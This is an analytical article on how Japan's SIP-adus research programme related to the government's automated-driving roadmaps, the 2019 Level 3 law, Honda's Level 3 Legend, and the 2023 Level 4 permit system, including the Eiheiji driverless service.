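# How Japan's SIP programme influenced automated driving law, roadmaps and safety assurance

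## SIP, the government roadmaps and how they worked together

The Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP) is a research programme that Japan's Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across ministries, began in 2014. SIP funds cross-ministry research and aims to take it from the laboratory into everyday use. Automated driving was one of its ten original themes. This theme, called SIP-adus ("automated driving for universal services"), ran in two phases, from 2014 to 2018 and from 2018 to 2022.

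Over roughly the same period, the government issued a yearly plan for the technology, the Public-Private ITS (intelligent transport systems) Initiative/Roadmaps, and changed its traffic and vehicle laws to allow cars to drive themselves on public roads. Honda began selling such a car in March 2021. People who worked on SIP-adus tend to present the research, the plan and the law as a single effort with the programme near its centre. But ministries, carmakers and United Nations rule-makers were all working on the same problem, so separate evidence is needed to show how much SIP contributed.

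### Levels of automation

Engineers grade automated driving from Level 0 to Level 5 on a scale from SAE International, an American standards body. Japan's government adopted the September 2016 version in *官民ITS構想・ロードマップ2017* (内閣官房IT総合戦略室, 2017), a summary of the 2017 roadmap by the Cabinet Secretariat's IT office. Up to Level 2, a person is still the driver and watches the road throughout. The system handles either steering or speed at Level 1 and both at Level 2. At Levels 3 and 4, the system does all the driving under set conditions. A person must take over when prompted at Level 3, but not at Level 4, even when something goes wrong. A Level 5 system would do all the driving without being limited to set conditions.

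Much of what a level means in practice depends on the operating conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. They include the kind of road, the speed, the traffic, the weather and the time of day. In 2016, for example, Audi announced a Level 3 function for motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, with the human driving once the jam clears. A high level with very narrow conditions can be less useful than a low level that works almost everywhere, so the 2017 roadmap laid out two routes. Makers of private cars would start at a low level with wide operating conditions and then raise the level, while operators of driverless services would start at Level 4 in a small area and then enlarge the area.

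### Who ran SIP-adus, and with what money

No single ministry could legalise automated driving. The National Police Agency (NPA) administers the Road Traffic Act, which sets drivers' duties. The transport ministry (MLIT) administers the Road Act and the Road Transport Vehicle Act, the second of which sets vehicle standards. The economy ministry (METI) handles industrial policy for carmakers, and the communications ministry allots radio frequencies. The table lists these powers alongside the money each body received in 2016, according to SIP's June 2016 research plan, 内閣府's *戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）自動走行システム 研究開発計画* (2016).

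| Body | What it controls | SIP-adus budget, 2016 (million yen) |
|---|---|---|
| METI | Car industry policy | 820 |
| Communications ministry | Radio frequencies, communications | 760 |
| Cabinet Office | SIP itself | 675 |
| NPA | Road Traffic Act, permits for road tests | 315 |
| MLIT | Road Transport Vehicle Act, Road Act | 49 |

The total was 2.62 billion yen. MLIT, whose vehicle standards would determine whether Level 3 cars could be sold, received less than 2% of it. The police money went largely on roadside and control-centre systems that send traffic-light and traffic-rule data to vehicles. SIP mainly funded technology, but it also paid for a little work close to rule-making. One MLIT study of how to keep automated systems reliable was meant to produce "future technical standards". It cost 15 million yen in 2014 and 10 million in 2015, then ended early.

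The fullest account of how the theme worked day to day is Seigo Kuzumaki's *Looking Back upon SIP-adus History*, a chapter of the programme's own final report. Kuzumaki directed the theme for most of its life, so the account is hardly neutral. The Cabinet Office chose the first programme director, Hiroyuki Watanabe, a senior technical executive at Toyota, at the end of 2013. Kuzumaki, also from Toyota, stood in when Watanabe fell ill in 2015 and took over after Watanabe's death in March 2016. Kuzumaki writes that putting someone from a private company in charge of a scheme that ministries had to join was an unprecedented experiment, and that the ministries were wary at first.

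In early 2014 a preparatory steering committee and three working groups held a total of up to seven meetings a month, and they kept up that pace after the official launch in June. Watanabe persuaded each ministry to send an official of counsellor rank to every meeting. Japanese civil servants change posts often and hand over quickly, and Kuzumaki credits the regular meetings with keeping the work moving despite the turnover.

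A weekly meeting for industry ran alongside these. Almost all the carmakers sent people, and anyone could come. Participants spoke for themselves and not for their companies, and nobody took minutes. According to Kuzumaki, the industry reached consensus at these meetings, and the ideas for a shared "dynamic map" (a detailed road map with live traffic data layered on top) and for research on how car and driver communicate first came up there. That may well be right, but without minutes outsiders cannot check who proposed what, or whether the carmakers brought plans they had already settled elsewhere.

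The budget offers some independent evidence that the ministries' existing projects dominated the programme at the start and that industry's ideas gained influence as it went on. Kuzumaki says the private sector's proposals accounted for under 100 million yen of a first-year total of about 2.5 billion. The 2016 research plan is consistent with that. It shows that the Cabinet Office's own projects, including the map, cost 85 million yen in 2014, and that the map trial cost only 30 million. By 2016 the Cabinet Office's share had grown roughly eightfold. Between those years, Kuzumaki cut and merged projects over the objections of existing contractors and directed money towards five priorities: the map, cybersecurity, the link between driver and machine, pedestrian accidents, and urban transport.

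SIP limited itself to what it called the cooperative area, meaning work that competing companies agree to do jointly. The limits of this area had to be negotiated because each carmaker set them differently. Kuzumaki found that arguing over definitions produced no progress, and that engineers responded far better to a small working example they could criticise.

In the first phase, the Cabinet Office funded the ministries one year at a time and each ministry ran its own tenders, which Kuzumaki calls very inefficient. From 2017 a state research agency, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization, took over and signed multi-year contracts. The second phase also formally included the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA), whereas the first had relied on volunteers. According to the final report of SIP-adus, Kuzumaki chaired the later steering committee, which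 included officials from the NPA, METI, the communications ministry, two bureaus of MLIT and the Digital Agency, as well as experts and industry bodies. The officials responsible for the traffic and vehicle laws were therefore in regular contact with the engineers, even though SIP had no power over either law.

### The roadmaps from 2014 to 2021

The roadmaps and SIP-adus originated independently, in different parts of government. In its June 2013 IT strategy, the government called for a plan that all ministries would share. The IT Strategic Headquarters, a cabinet-level body, issued the first roadmap in June 2014, the same month that SIP-adus began, and revised it every year until June 2021.

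The roadmap's targets changed between editions. *官民ITS構想・ロードマップ2016* (高度情報通信ネットワーク社会推進戦略本部, 2016) concentrated on two goals for 2020: automated driving on expressways and driverless transport services in limited areas. The final edition, *官民ITS構想・ロードマップ* (高度情報通信ネットワーク社会推進戦略本部・官民データ活用推進戦略会議, 2021), reviewed the country's progress.

| Target | 2016 roadmap | 2017 roadmap | Position in mid-2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
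| Level 3 car on expressways | Around 2020 | Around 2020 | Approved November 2020, on sale March 2021 |
| Driverless service in limited areas | By 2020 | By 2020, at Level 4 | Level 2 on public roads; new date around fiscal 2022 |
| Level 4 private car | Around 2025, for whole journeys | Around 2025, on expressways | Around 2025, on expressways |
| Truck platoons on expressways | No market date | 2022 or later | "On schedule" |

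The target in the third row became much narrower in 2017, though its level and year stayed the same. In 2016 the government still used an older American scale with four levels, on which Level 4 meant that the system drove the entire journey. The 2017 edition used the SAE scale, which allows Level 4 within limits, so the target could be confined to expressways and still be called Level 4. Anyone comparing Japanese targets across these years has to account for the change of scale.

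A footnote in the 2016 roadmap also describes the dates as shared goals for effort, to which neither government nor industry was committed. The government aimed only to make it possible for companies to sell Level 3 and 4 systems. At that point no Japanese carmaker had publicly announced a car in which the system, rather than the driver, would bear responsibility. This counts against the idea that the government based the Level 3 date simply on what carmakers were about to do anyway.

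### Influence in both directions

The history chart in the 2017 roadmap marks joint sessions between the roadmap's drafting group and SIP's committee three times between 2014 and 2017. Two of the six drafting meetings for the 2017 edition were joint ones. The first, on 7 December 2016, covered recent developments and the definitions of the automation levels. The second, on 28 March 2017, covered the outline of the new roadmap and the basic approach to the government-wide statement on legal change that appeared in April 2018. SIP's committee was therefore present when officials discussed how to reform the law, but the record does not show what its members said or whether it changed anything.

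In 2016, the government roadmap largely set SIP's deadlines. The Headquarters adopted the roadmap on 20 May, and SIP revised its research plan on 23 June. The research plan cites the roadmap and shares its main dates, which were 2020 for an advanced Level 2 system, around 2020 for Level 3 and around 2025 for Level 4. According to the plan's change log, SIP altered its definitions of the levels to match related documents. SIP also left its numerical indicators for industry to be settled with the roadmap's drafting group. It kept at least one date that is missing from the roadmap's timetable, 2017 for a Level 2 system using traffic-light and congestion data.

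Influence also ran the other way, because the roadmap needed evidence that only SIP was preparing to collect. SIP planned large field trials on public roads from fiscal 2017, and the 2016 roadmap gave them three jobs that bore on rules:

- Trials with many ordinary drivers would examine over-trust, where people rely on a system beyond its limits. JAMA-style voluntary guidelines for the industry might follow.
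- Test cars would log accidents, near misses, sudden braking and the moments when drivers took back control, so that officials could compare the systems with human drivers.
- Researchers would watch how automated and ordinary cars behaved around each other, and whether an automated car should carry a light to identify itself. The results would inform rules on giving way.

The roadmap left the detailed design of the trials to SIP's committee. Foreign carmakers were free to join.

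Both documents, however, followed a commitment by the prime minister. In November 2015 Shinzo Abe told a meeting of ministers and business leaders that Japan would have driverless transport and automated expressway driving for the 2020 Tokyo Olympics, and that the necessary trials would be possible by 2017. The roadmap cites this as a reason for its revision. Kuzumaki says that, that same autumn, the acting director explained SIP's work to the government's science council, where Abe then said that large trials would take place in 2017. After that, according to Kuzumaki, support from the ministries became easier to get. If so, SIP helped prompt the promise that then set its own deadline. Kuzumaki also says that the research and the roadmaps "worked in tandem". The documents support this for 2015 to 2017, although the prime minister's office set the timetable for both.

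### Which targets Japan met

In its 2021 roadmap, the Japanese government concluded that the country had "largely" met its 2020 goals. This self-assessment is better supported for some goals than for others.

Level 3 is the clearest success. MLIT approved Honda's car in November 2020 and sales began in March 2021, which roughly meets the target of "around 2020". Companies had also mapped about 30,000 km of expressways and other motor-only roads in high definition by the end of fiscal 2018.

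The 2017 edition set a target of a driverless service at Level 4 by 2020. By then, one service had run for more than a year without an accident in a space reserved for automated vehicles, at a standard described as "equivalent to Level 4". On 1 April 2021 it was operating on public roads at Level 2, with a human still responsible. A second service had started at Level 3, at low speed, following an electromagnetic guide line in the road. According to a footnote, the target had expressed a hope that Level 4 would arrive by 2020. On the plain wording of 2017, Japan missed the target, and the new date for a service with remote monitoring only, around fiscal 2022, is a two-year delay.

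Japan also missed its target of no more than 2,500 road deaths in 2020, recording 2,839. This was a national goal pursued through many policies, but SIP had also made it the first of its own aims. The 2016 research plan had already described the goal as very hard to reach, since deaths had edged up to 4,117 in 2015. Deaths fell by nearly a third between 2015 and 2020, but Level 3 cars cannot have contributed because none was on sale before 2021.

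The 2021 edition also moved away from a plan built around automation. It predicted that automated vehicles would work only in limited areas for some time, and concluded that such a plan could no longer solve the country's transport problems by itself. It set a broader goal for 2030, a safe and convenient "digital transport society", and gave the new Digital Agency three priorities: a platform for sharing transport data, further progress on automated driving, and wider use of drones and delivery robots.

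In August 2022 the government replaced the roadmaps with the Vision of Mobility and Society 2022. Jun Usami of the Digital Agency writes in the final report of SIP-adus that it did so because many local projects had stopped once their trials ended. The Vision starts from what residents need and works back to the technology. It covers everything "from walking to flying", including automated driving, road space, mobility services, drones and flying cars. Usami describes it as a snapshot that the agency would keep updating.

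### SIP-adus as "mission-oriented" policy

The most ambitious reading of all this comes from Tateo Arimoto of the National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies, who contributed a chapter to the same volume as Kuzumaki. Arimoto places SIP-adus within "mission-oriented innovation policy", a term the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses for a coordinated package of research and innovation measures aimed at a problem in society. The OECD, working with 13 countries including Japan, describes such policies in three layers, and Arimoto assigns a part of the Japanese system to each:

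- Strategic direction, meaning goals and dates, came from the roadmaps.
- Policy coordination was the work of SIP-adus and its director, who had to get ministries to use their separate powers over funding, law, licensing and standards at the right time.
- Implementation fell to the companies, universities and local governments that did the research and ran the trials.

This is a fair description of who did what, and it explains why a research programme spent so much effort on meetings, but it simplifies events. SIP's committee sat in on the drafting of the roadmaps, so members of the second layer helped to write the first, and Arimoto's diagram leaves out the prime minister. Arimoto was also a deputy director of SIP-adus and a member of the steering committee for the OECD's study, which makes the statement that the programme was attracting international attention somewhat less reliable.

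Insiders disagree about why the theme changed its name in 2018. Arimoto reads the change as a deliberate statement of social purpose. Kuzumaki says the name changed because SIP's Governing Board, which oversees every theme, had pressed the team to take up new problems instead of finishing old ones, and because most people in Japan were by then using the newer term for automated driving.

The sharpest criticism in Kuzumaki's account came from the Governing Board, which found that universities had too small a part in the first phase because industry was leading. In response, SIP recruited academics for the second phase. Under the 2016 research plan, the Board was to bring in outside experts to judge the theme every year, with a follow-up review about three years after it ended. The criteria included how well the ministries had worked together and how close the results were to practical use,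 but none covered whether the laws would have changed without SIP. The OECD's framework could not have settled that either, because by Arimoto's account countries had yet to agree on a common way to evaluate such policies.

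## The Level 3 law of 2019 and what led to it

Before April 2020, nobody in Japan could lawfully use a Level 3 car as its makers intended, because the country's two main motoring laws had been written for human drivers. The Road Traffic Act required drivers to operate the steering wheel and brakes reliably, and barred them from using a hand-held phone or staring at a screen on the move, so watching a film while the car drove itself would have been illegal. MLIT's chapter in the SIP-adus final report points out that the drafters of the other law, the Road Transport Vehicle Act of 1951, did not consider that anything other than a person might operate a vehicle. Carmakers therefore had standards to meet for brakes and lights, but none for equipment that replaced the driver.

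Officials were more cautious than the law required. In a volume of interviews from 内閣府 (the Cabinet Office), Hidenobu Kubota of MLIT, who represented Japan in United Nations talks on vehicle rules, says that around 2012 everyone in Japan believed it was illegal to take both hands off the wheel, although the actual ban was on automatic steering, in a UN regulation known as R79. MLIT worried that drivers would trust automation too much. An earlier ministry guideline had even told carmakers that automatic brakes should soften a collision rather than prevent it, and must not bring a car to a complete stop, in case drivers came to rely on them. European officials, who Kubota now thinks were right, wanted brakes that stopped the car. Japan lost the argument at the UN partly because it had no data to show that over-trust occurred.

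### The 2018 Outline

In April 2018 the cabinet-level body that issued the roadmaps published the Outline, which set the direction of reform for every ministry. It covered a transitional period, from about 2020 to 2025, when a small number of automated vehicles would share the roads with ordinary ones.

The government told MLIT to define what a safe automated vehicle was, first in guidelines and then in binding standards. It told the NPA to revise the traffic rules in step with international discussions, since Japan is a party to the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every vehicle to have a driver. It kept the compensation rules largely unchanged, so the person who operates a vehicle for their own benefit, usually its owner, would still have to pay injured people, and insurers could then seek to recover the money from a manufacturer whose system was at fault. The government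 also wanted automated vehicles to carry data recorders so that investigators could tell whether the person or the system had been driving.

Parliament passed amendments to both Acts in May 2019, and their main provisions took effect in April 2020.

### What a Level 3 driver must do

The amended Road Traffic Act extended the definition of "driving" to include using an automated driving system. The person behind the wheel is therefore still a driver, who needs a licence, must be sober and has a general duty to drive safely. The new rules for drivers who use such a system are in Article 71-4-2, which has two parts.

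The first part forbids drivers to use the system outside its operating conditions. The second lifts the ban on hand-held phones and screens while the system is driving, but only if three things are true:

- The vehicle is not defective.
- The system is within its operating conditions.
- The driver is in a state to notice at once if either of those stops being true, and to take the controls reliably.

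These provisions together create a duty to take over, although no single clause orders the driver to respond to a takeover request. Continuing to use the system once it leaves its operating conditions is an offence, and a driver may look at a phone only while able to notice that this has happened. A driver may therefore read a message but may not sleep. The Act does not specify how many seconds the driver has to take over.

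Under Article 63-2-2, nobody may drive a car with such a system unless it can properly record when the system was operating, and the car's user must keep the records. A police officer who stops a car that appears defective may ask to see them, and may ask the manufacturer to put them into readable form.

### What the car must be

The amended Road Transport Vehicle Act created a new class of regulated equipment, the "automated driving device". It consists of sensors, a computer and software that replace all of the driver's perception, prediction, judgement and operation under conditions the transport minister attaches to each device. It must also include a recorder. The traffic law relies on this definition and requires the driver to observe the minister's conditions.

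In the SIP-adus report, MLIT lists three further changes. Companies need the minister's approval before sending certain wireless software updates to cars already on the road, since an update could change how an approved car drives. Garages need certification to service or modify automated systems, and manufacturers must give them the technical information to do so. Inspection bodies across the country gained access to the data they need for electronic checks of a car's systems.

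The vehicle law covered Level 3 and Level 4 from the start, but the traffic law still required a driver who could take over. Driverless Level 4 operation therefore required a further amendment in 2022.

In March 2020 MLIT issued a safety standard for automated vehicles, which it describes as the first in the world. The standard built on the ministry's 2018 guidelines, and a UN regulation with equivalent requirements followed in June. According to MLIT's summary, the rules for expressways limit the system to driving in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without changing lanes.

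### The Honda Legend

On 11 November 2020 MLIT granted type designation, which is approval for a whole model, to a version of Honda's Legend saloon. It was the first Level 3 car in the world to receive such approval. Honda called the automated function Traffic Jam Pilot, and the operating conditions were as narrow as the name suggests:

- **Road:** an expressway or similar road, away from sharp bends, toll gates and merging lanes.
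- **Traffic:** congestion, with other vehicles ahead and behind in the same lane.
- **Speed:** below about 30 km/h to start, and no more than about 50 km/h after that.
- **Surroundings:** no heavy rain, snow or thick fog, and working map and satellite-positioning data.
- **Driver:** upright, with the seat belt fastened.

Yasuyuki Koga, who managed SIP-adus at the Cabinet Office, recalls in the 内閣府 interviews that the science minister, Shinji Inoue, rode in a Legend in April 2021 but saw only the Level 2 functions. The pandemic had emptied the roads, so there was no traffic jam in which the Level 3 function could operate.

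Honda offered 100 Level 3 Legends from March 2021, on lease only, at a list price of 11 million yen. The launch showed that a company could get a Level 3 car through the new legal process, but it was too small to show whether the public wanted one. In June 2022 UN negotiators agreed to raise the maximum speed for systems like the Legend's to 130 km/h and to allow lane changes, but in November the Legend was still the only Level 3 model in Japan, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府).

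### SIP's maps

The Legend also contains a high-definition map, SIP's most tangible contribution to Level 3. Such a map records lanes, kerbs and roadside structures precisely enough to determine which lane the car is in. Kuzumaki explains that commissioning its own map would have been a heavy burden for each carmaker, but that mapping companies made their living by selling map data and did not want to share it. SIP's participants settled this by agreeing to map jointly the minimum set of road features an automated car needed and to compete on everything else. Carmakers also had to compromise, because they initially disagreed on whether the map should be accurate to 5 cm or 10 cm.

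Surveying-equipment makers, map publishers and carmakers set up a planning company in June 2016 and turned it into an operating business a year later. The company, now called Dynamic Map Platform, tested its maps on the Tomei Expressway in SIP's large trial of 2017. In 2018 it began selling the maps, which cover about 30,000 km when each direction is counted separately. It collected the data with its own survey vehicles. Katsuya Abe, who ran the intelligent transport office in MLIT's Road Bureau, says in the Cabinet Office (内閣府) volume that the ministry had digital drawings of its roads but had not designed them for this use, and that converting them could have taken longer than surveying the roads again.

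SIP probably brought the maps forward and made them cheaper, but Japan would have had them anyway. Kenichiro Yoshida, who was in charge of the subject at METI during the first phase, says in the same volume that development would have gone ahead without SIP, but that SIP made it more efficient. His concession deserves some weight because the book celebrates the programme and he praises it warmly elsewhere in the interview. Abe often wondered whether public money was paying for work that companies should have funded themselves.

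The maps also had a market that did not depend on the new law. Nissan was the first carmaker to adopt them, in 2019, for a Level 2 system that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on expressways while they watched the road. Neither amended Act requires a high-definition map. Map data mattered legally for the Legend because Honda had designed the car to use it, and MLIT wrote that into the car's operating conditions. The maps therefore help explain how Honda built the car, but not why parliament changed the law.

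### Research on handing back control

SIP's research on drivers is the part of its work closest to the content of the traffic law. In the first phase, researchers measured how looking away from the road, thinking about something else and growing drowsy each affected people's driving after they took over. In the second phase, they asked how long a distracted person needs to become ready to drive.

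Toshihisa Sato and colleagues, from the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology and the University of Tokyo, describe the later experiments in the SIP-adus report. Volunteers played Tetris on a tablet in a driving simulator while the car drove itself at about 60 km/h in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway. After a few minutes they had to take over and change lanes within a set stretch of road. The researchers tracked the volunteers' eye and head movements and counted how many changed lanes without a collision.

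In the first experiment, with 30 drivers, those who put the game down and looked around for a minute before taking over succeeded significantly more often than those who did not. During that minute, the share of time these drivers spent looking ahead rose for about 20 seconds and was steady from about 30 seconds onwards. Sato and colleagues proposed this levelling-off as a sign that a driver is ready. In a further test, 20 drivers said aloud what they were noticing, and the number of remarks about the traffic rose and levelled off in much the same way.

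In another experiment, thirty drivers had 0, 5, 10, 20 or 55 seconds to look around before taking over. The longest interval was the only one after which they changed lanes as successfully as people who had been driving manually all along. The experiment included no interval between 20 and 55 seconds, so the time a driver needs could be well under 55 seconds.

A final experiment compared ways of preparing 120 drivers to take over. A countdown helped, and so did having drivers hold the wheel in a driving posture while they looked around. An alarm that sounded when they failed to look around made no difference.

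These results suggest that a person can have both hands on the wheel well before they understand the traffic around them. That raises a concern about a law under which the driver must be able to notice a problem and take the controls at once. The results do not show that the law is unworkable, because the simulated car was moving faster than the Legend's system allows and the drivers had to change lanes immediately, which is harder than following a queue.

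Satoshi Kitazaki, who led SIP's human factors research, writes in the SIP-adus report that two technical reports from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included the first-phase results. ISO TR 21959-1, from 2018, describes the stages by which the system and driver exchange control. ISO TR 21959-2, from 2020, covers the design of takeover experiments, including which scenarios and measurements to use. Japanese and American delegates jointly led both projects. Technical reports provide information and guidance that carmakers do not have to follow. The same ISO group failed to agree on a firmer specification for driver-monitoring systems and settled for another technical report in 2022.

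Neither Sato and colleagues nor Kitazaki connects this research to the duties in the Road Traffic Act. SIP's second phase began in 2018, the year of the Outline, and parliament passed the law in May 2019, so only first-phase findings could have informed much of the drafting. The 2016 roadmap had projected no more than voluntary guidelines from SIP's work on over-trust.

### Who gets the credit for the law

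The official accounts agree on the order of events but differ over how much SIP had to do with them.

| Account | What led to the amendments | What SIP contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office officials in the SIP-adus report | The Outline, followed by studies in each ministry | Maps that the Legend used |
| Kuzumaki in the final report | The Outline | Research that kept pace with the roadmaps |
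| MLIT's vehicle officials in the SIP-adus report | The Outline, with the ministry's own guidelines preparing the standard | Closer cooperation between ministries and faster development |

Kuzumaki made a stronger claim in an interview for the Cabinet Office's *Implementation of world's leading automated driving technology*. He said that SIP-adus had worked towards 2020 since its launch in 2014 and that, "as a result", the two amended Acts came into force in 2020. In the same answer he shared the credit among industry, universities and government, and called the outcome "one of the achievements of SIP-adus". His more careful account in the final report is easier to defend. The joint session of March 2017 on the approach to the Outline is still the best evidence of a direct link.

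Kuzumaki suggests that SIP could have affected the law's timing through a large public test-ride event that it was planning with JAMA for the 2020 Tokyo Olympics. He says this shared deadline sped up development, even in areas where the companies competed, and helped keep technical and legal work in step. The pandemic led the organisers to postpone the event, but parliament had already passed the law by then.

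MLIT officials describe SIP's influence differently. Abe says in the Cabinet Office interviews that discussions in SIP led to changes in the law, but he joined only towards the end of the first phase, and his Road Bureau was not responsible for either of the Acts amended in 2019. Yoshitaka Tada, who wrote the chapter for the bureau that handles vehicle standards, credits SIP with better cooperation and faster technical progress but does not say that it shaped the law.

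Kubota's account suggests that the vehicle rules had a different origin. In 2013, the year before SIP began, Kubota and a German official agreed over dinner to co-chair a UN expert group on automatic steering. Carmakers around the world wanted the ban in R79 relaxed, and Audi was asking for rules in time for a Level 3 car it hoped to launch in 2015. The group soon found that it could not discuss steering without braking and acceleration, and concluded that automated driving needed its own regulation. Kubota says that MLIT's 2018 guidelines distilled the group's talks while they were still going on. The Japanese standard of March 2020 drew on those guidelines. This work would have existed without SIP, though SIP may have helped Japanese officials and companies keep up with it.

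Yoshida describes a less direct influence from SIP. He says working in the programme convinced him that ministries had to cooperate, and in 2015 METI and MLIT set up a separate study group on the business of automated driving, whose members included senior carmaker executives. The group's conclusions went into the roadmap each year. If Yoshida is right, SIP helped to create the habits and contacts that the later reforms relied on, even where it did not supply their content.

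The case for SIP's influence is weakest for the driver's duties. The NPA had been running its own expert panels on automated driving since October 2015, two and a half years before the Outline. In the SIP-adus report, the agency lists four projects for SIP's second phase: sending traffic-light data to cars from roadside units, sending it to them through the cloud, using satellite positioning to give buses priority at lights, and making data on traffic regulations more accurate. None of them concerns what a driver may do while the system drives, or when the driver must take over.

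Mitsuhiro Makino, who joined the NPA in 2020 and oversaw its work on the next amendment, describes how officials write traffic rules for automated vehicles in an essay in the Cabinet Office (内閣府) volume. Makino recommends the 2020 roadmap as a near-complete guide to the subject, and thanks the expert panel, other ministries, carmakers, transport operators and NPA colleagues. The essay's text does not mention SIP, although the book was published to mark SIP's achievements.

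## The Level 4 permit system and the services that followed

Under the 2019 law, a driver still had to carry out many of the Road Traffic Act's duties, but a Level 4 vehicle may not have a driver.

Kagoshima Prefectural Police's *特定自動運行に係る許可制度に関する解釈及び運用上の留意事項について* (2023), an instruction to its officers, explains the reasoning behind the permit system. An automated system can steer, brake and keep to a speed limit, but it cannot help an injured pedestrian or report a crash. With current technology, it also struggles to follow a police officer's directions or make way for an ambulance. Parliament therefore divided the driver's duties. MLIT's vehicle approval covers those the system can perform, and the company running the service takes on the rest. The authorities check the company's arrangements before the service starts. The government promulgated the amendment on 27 April 2022, and it took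 effect on 1 April 2023.

### What counts as driverless

The amended Road Traffic Act, *道路交通法* (1960), uses the term "specified automated operation" for driverless running and excludes it from the definition of driving. A journey on a public road has to meet three conditions to qualify:

- The system stays within the operating conditions that MLIT has attached to it.
- If the vehicle becomes defective or leaves those conditions, the system can immediately bring it to a safe stop by itself.
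- Nobody has the job of working the controls in response to the road and traffic.

The last condition excludes much of what companies describe as Level 4. A safety driver who watches the road and never touches the wheel is still legally driving, and so is someone who controls an empty vehicle from an office. The law firm City-Yuwa Partners explains in *Autonomous Vehicles* that companies can test any level of automation on public roads without advance permission if the vehicle meets the safety standards, a person in the driver's seat watches constantly and is ready to step in, and the vehicle obeys traffic law. A company can therefore test Level 4 technology for years before it needs a Level 4 permit.

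### Getting a permit

The operator applies to the prefecture's Public Safety Commission, a civilian board that oversees the police. A route that crosses a prefectural border needs a permit from the commission on each side.

The application must include an operating plan that identifies the vehicle, the exact route, the days and hours of service, and the people or goods on board. The plan also states what weather and road features the service depends on, where the control room is, how the operator will train its staff, and who will respond to an emergency and with what equipment. Kagoshima's officers are instructed to watch for vague answers, such as "daytime" for the hours or "luggage" for the cargo.

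The commission then applies five tests, and for three of them it must ask for another authority's opinion.

| Test | Opinion the commission must seek |
|---|---|
| The vehicle is capable of driverless operation | MLIT |
| The plan keeps the vehicle within its operating conditions | MLIT |
| The operator and its staff can carry out their duties | None |
| The service will not seriously obstruct other traffic | None |
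| The service carries people or goods and benefits local residents | Mayor of each municipality on the route |

The commission may also consult the prefectural governor, the road's managers, academics, residents' associations or chambers of commerce. Mayors have no veto, but the commission must take their objections into account.

Before an operator applies for a permit, MLIT assesses the automated system and issues a document listing its operating conditions, which the operator attaches to its application. If those conditions require a magnetic guide line in the road and rule out thick fog, for example, the operator's plan cannot include streets without the line or service in thick fog. The ministry's detailed vehicle standard, *道路運送車両の保安基準の細目を定める告示* (2023), requires a system to be able to stop the vehicle before it leaves its operating conditions, although a Level 3 system may instead warn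 the driver in good time.

The test of local benefit exists because even a well-run driverless vehicle may slow other traffic, and residents should get something in return. A village shuttle can pass this test easily, but a private car would have much more trouble because its owner would need a fixed route, set hours, a trained supervisor and a case that the trips help the neighbours. The roadmaps had aimed for Level 4 private cars on expressways around 2025, but the permit system offers them no practical way onto the road. The lawyer Masaki Mizukoshi, writing in The Legal 500's *Rulemaking developments for Level 4 autonomous driving*, expected from the start that Level 4 systems would go into buses, taxis and trucks.

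### The supervisor's duties

Every service needs a supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or monitors it from the control room. A control room must constantly receive clear pictures from all around and inside the vehicle, along with sound and the vehicle's location. The supervisor must be able to talk to people in and near the vehicle. The equipment does not have to display every picture all the time, which makes it easier for one person to look after several vehicles. If the connection fails, the equipment must alert the supervisor, who must end the driverless run immediately.

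Supervisors need a driving licence only if, under the plan, they would drive the vehicle after the system stops. Most of their duties begin when the system stops. They must check whether the vehicle has had an accident, is blocking a fire engine, has stopped illegally, or is stuck on a level crossing or in an expressway lane. They must also find out whether a police officer is giving orders and make sure the vehicle follows them.

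### After an accident

A supervisor on board must help the injured, remove dangers from the road and report to the police, just as a driver must. A remote supervisor calls the fire service, which runs Japan's ambulances, reports to the police, and sends a colleague to make the road safe. The law sets no deadline for the colleague to arrive, although the police check beforehand how long the journey would take. Until then, an injured person may have nobody from the operator with them. The commission can require the operator, as a condition of the permit, to ask passengers to help.

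The local police chief can suspend the permit for up to 30 days from the accident. Kagoshima Prefectural Police instruct their officers to do so whenever the vehicle's behaviour appears to have caused the crash, but not when, for example, another car hits it from behind at a red light. The commission can then order changes, suspend the permit for up to six months or revoke it. To take any of these steps, it must find a breach of the law or show that the plan no longer passes the five tests; an accident alone is not enough. An operator that loses its permit cannot get another anywhere in Japan for five years.

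It is harder to say who is to blame. A driverless vehicle must obey speed limits, which apply to vehicles, but not the ban on unnecessary sudden braking, which applies to drivers. If a software error makes a vehicle break the speed limit and nobody acted carelessly or deliberately, there may be no one to punish, although the commission can still act against the permit. If the vehicle kills or injures someone, prosecutors could charge the operator, the supervisor or the system's developer with professional negligence, but only if that person's carelessness caused the accident.

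### Eiheiji, the first permit

The first service to go through this process was in Eiheiji, a town in Fukui Prefecture. Small electric carts run at up to 12 km/h along about 2 km of a former railway line, following a guide cable under the surface. The route has little other traffic, which makes it one of the easier places in Japan to run a vehicle without a driver.

In November 2018, one remote driver monitored and operated two vehicles there on public roads, and a Level 3 service followed in March 2021. That year METI and MLIT began the RoAD to the L4 project to prepare services for Level 4. According to METI, the members of the consortium that worked on remote monitoring were the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, Soliton Systems, Mitsubishi Electric and Yamaha Motor.

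MLIT approved the Eiheiji system on 30 March 2023, the first Level 4 approval in Japan. A local company, Machidukuri ZEN Connect, then applied to Fukui's commission, which granted the permit in May. The roadmaps' revised target for such a service was around fiscal 2022, which ended on 31 March 2023. The permit law took effect the next day, so Eiheiji could not legally have met the target, which it missed by a few weeks.

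In October 2023 one of the carts struck a parked bicycle at low speed, but nobody was hurt. The operator halted the service and resumed it in March 2024, after the developers had improved the system's ability to recognise bicycles. The long stoppage was in keeping with Kagoshima's instruction that operators should stay off the road after an accident until they have established the cause and taken steps to prevent another. A small town that depends on the service could therefore be without transport for months after a minor collision.

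### SIP's trials in the countryside and in Tokyo

SIP ran separate trials in rural areas, where bus companies were losing passengers and older people who gave up driving had few ways to get around. The trials were based mainly at *michi-no-eki*, roadside rest stops that often have shops and local services. According to the SIP-adus final report, the trials began in September 2017 and had run automated vehicles on public roads in 18 places by July 2022. Four of the sites later began regular services. The first was Kamikoani in Akita Prefecture, where a locally run service started in November 2019.

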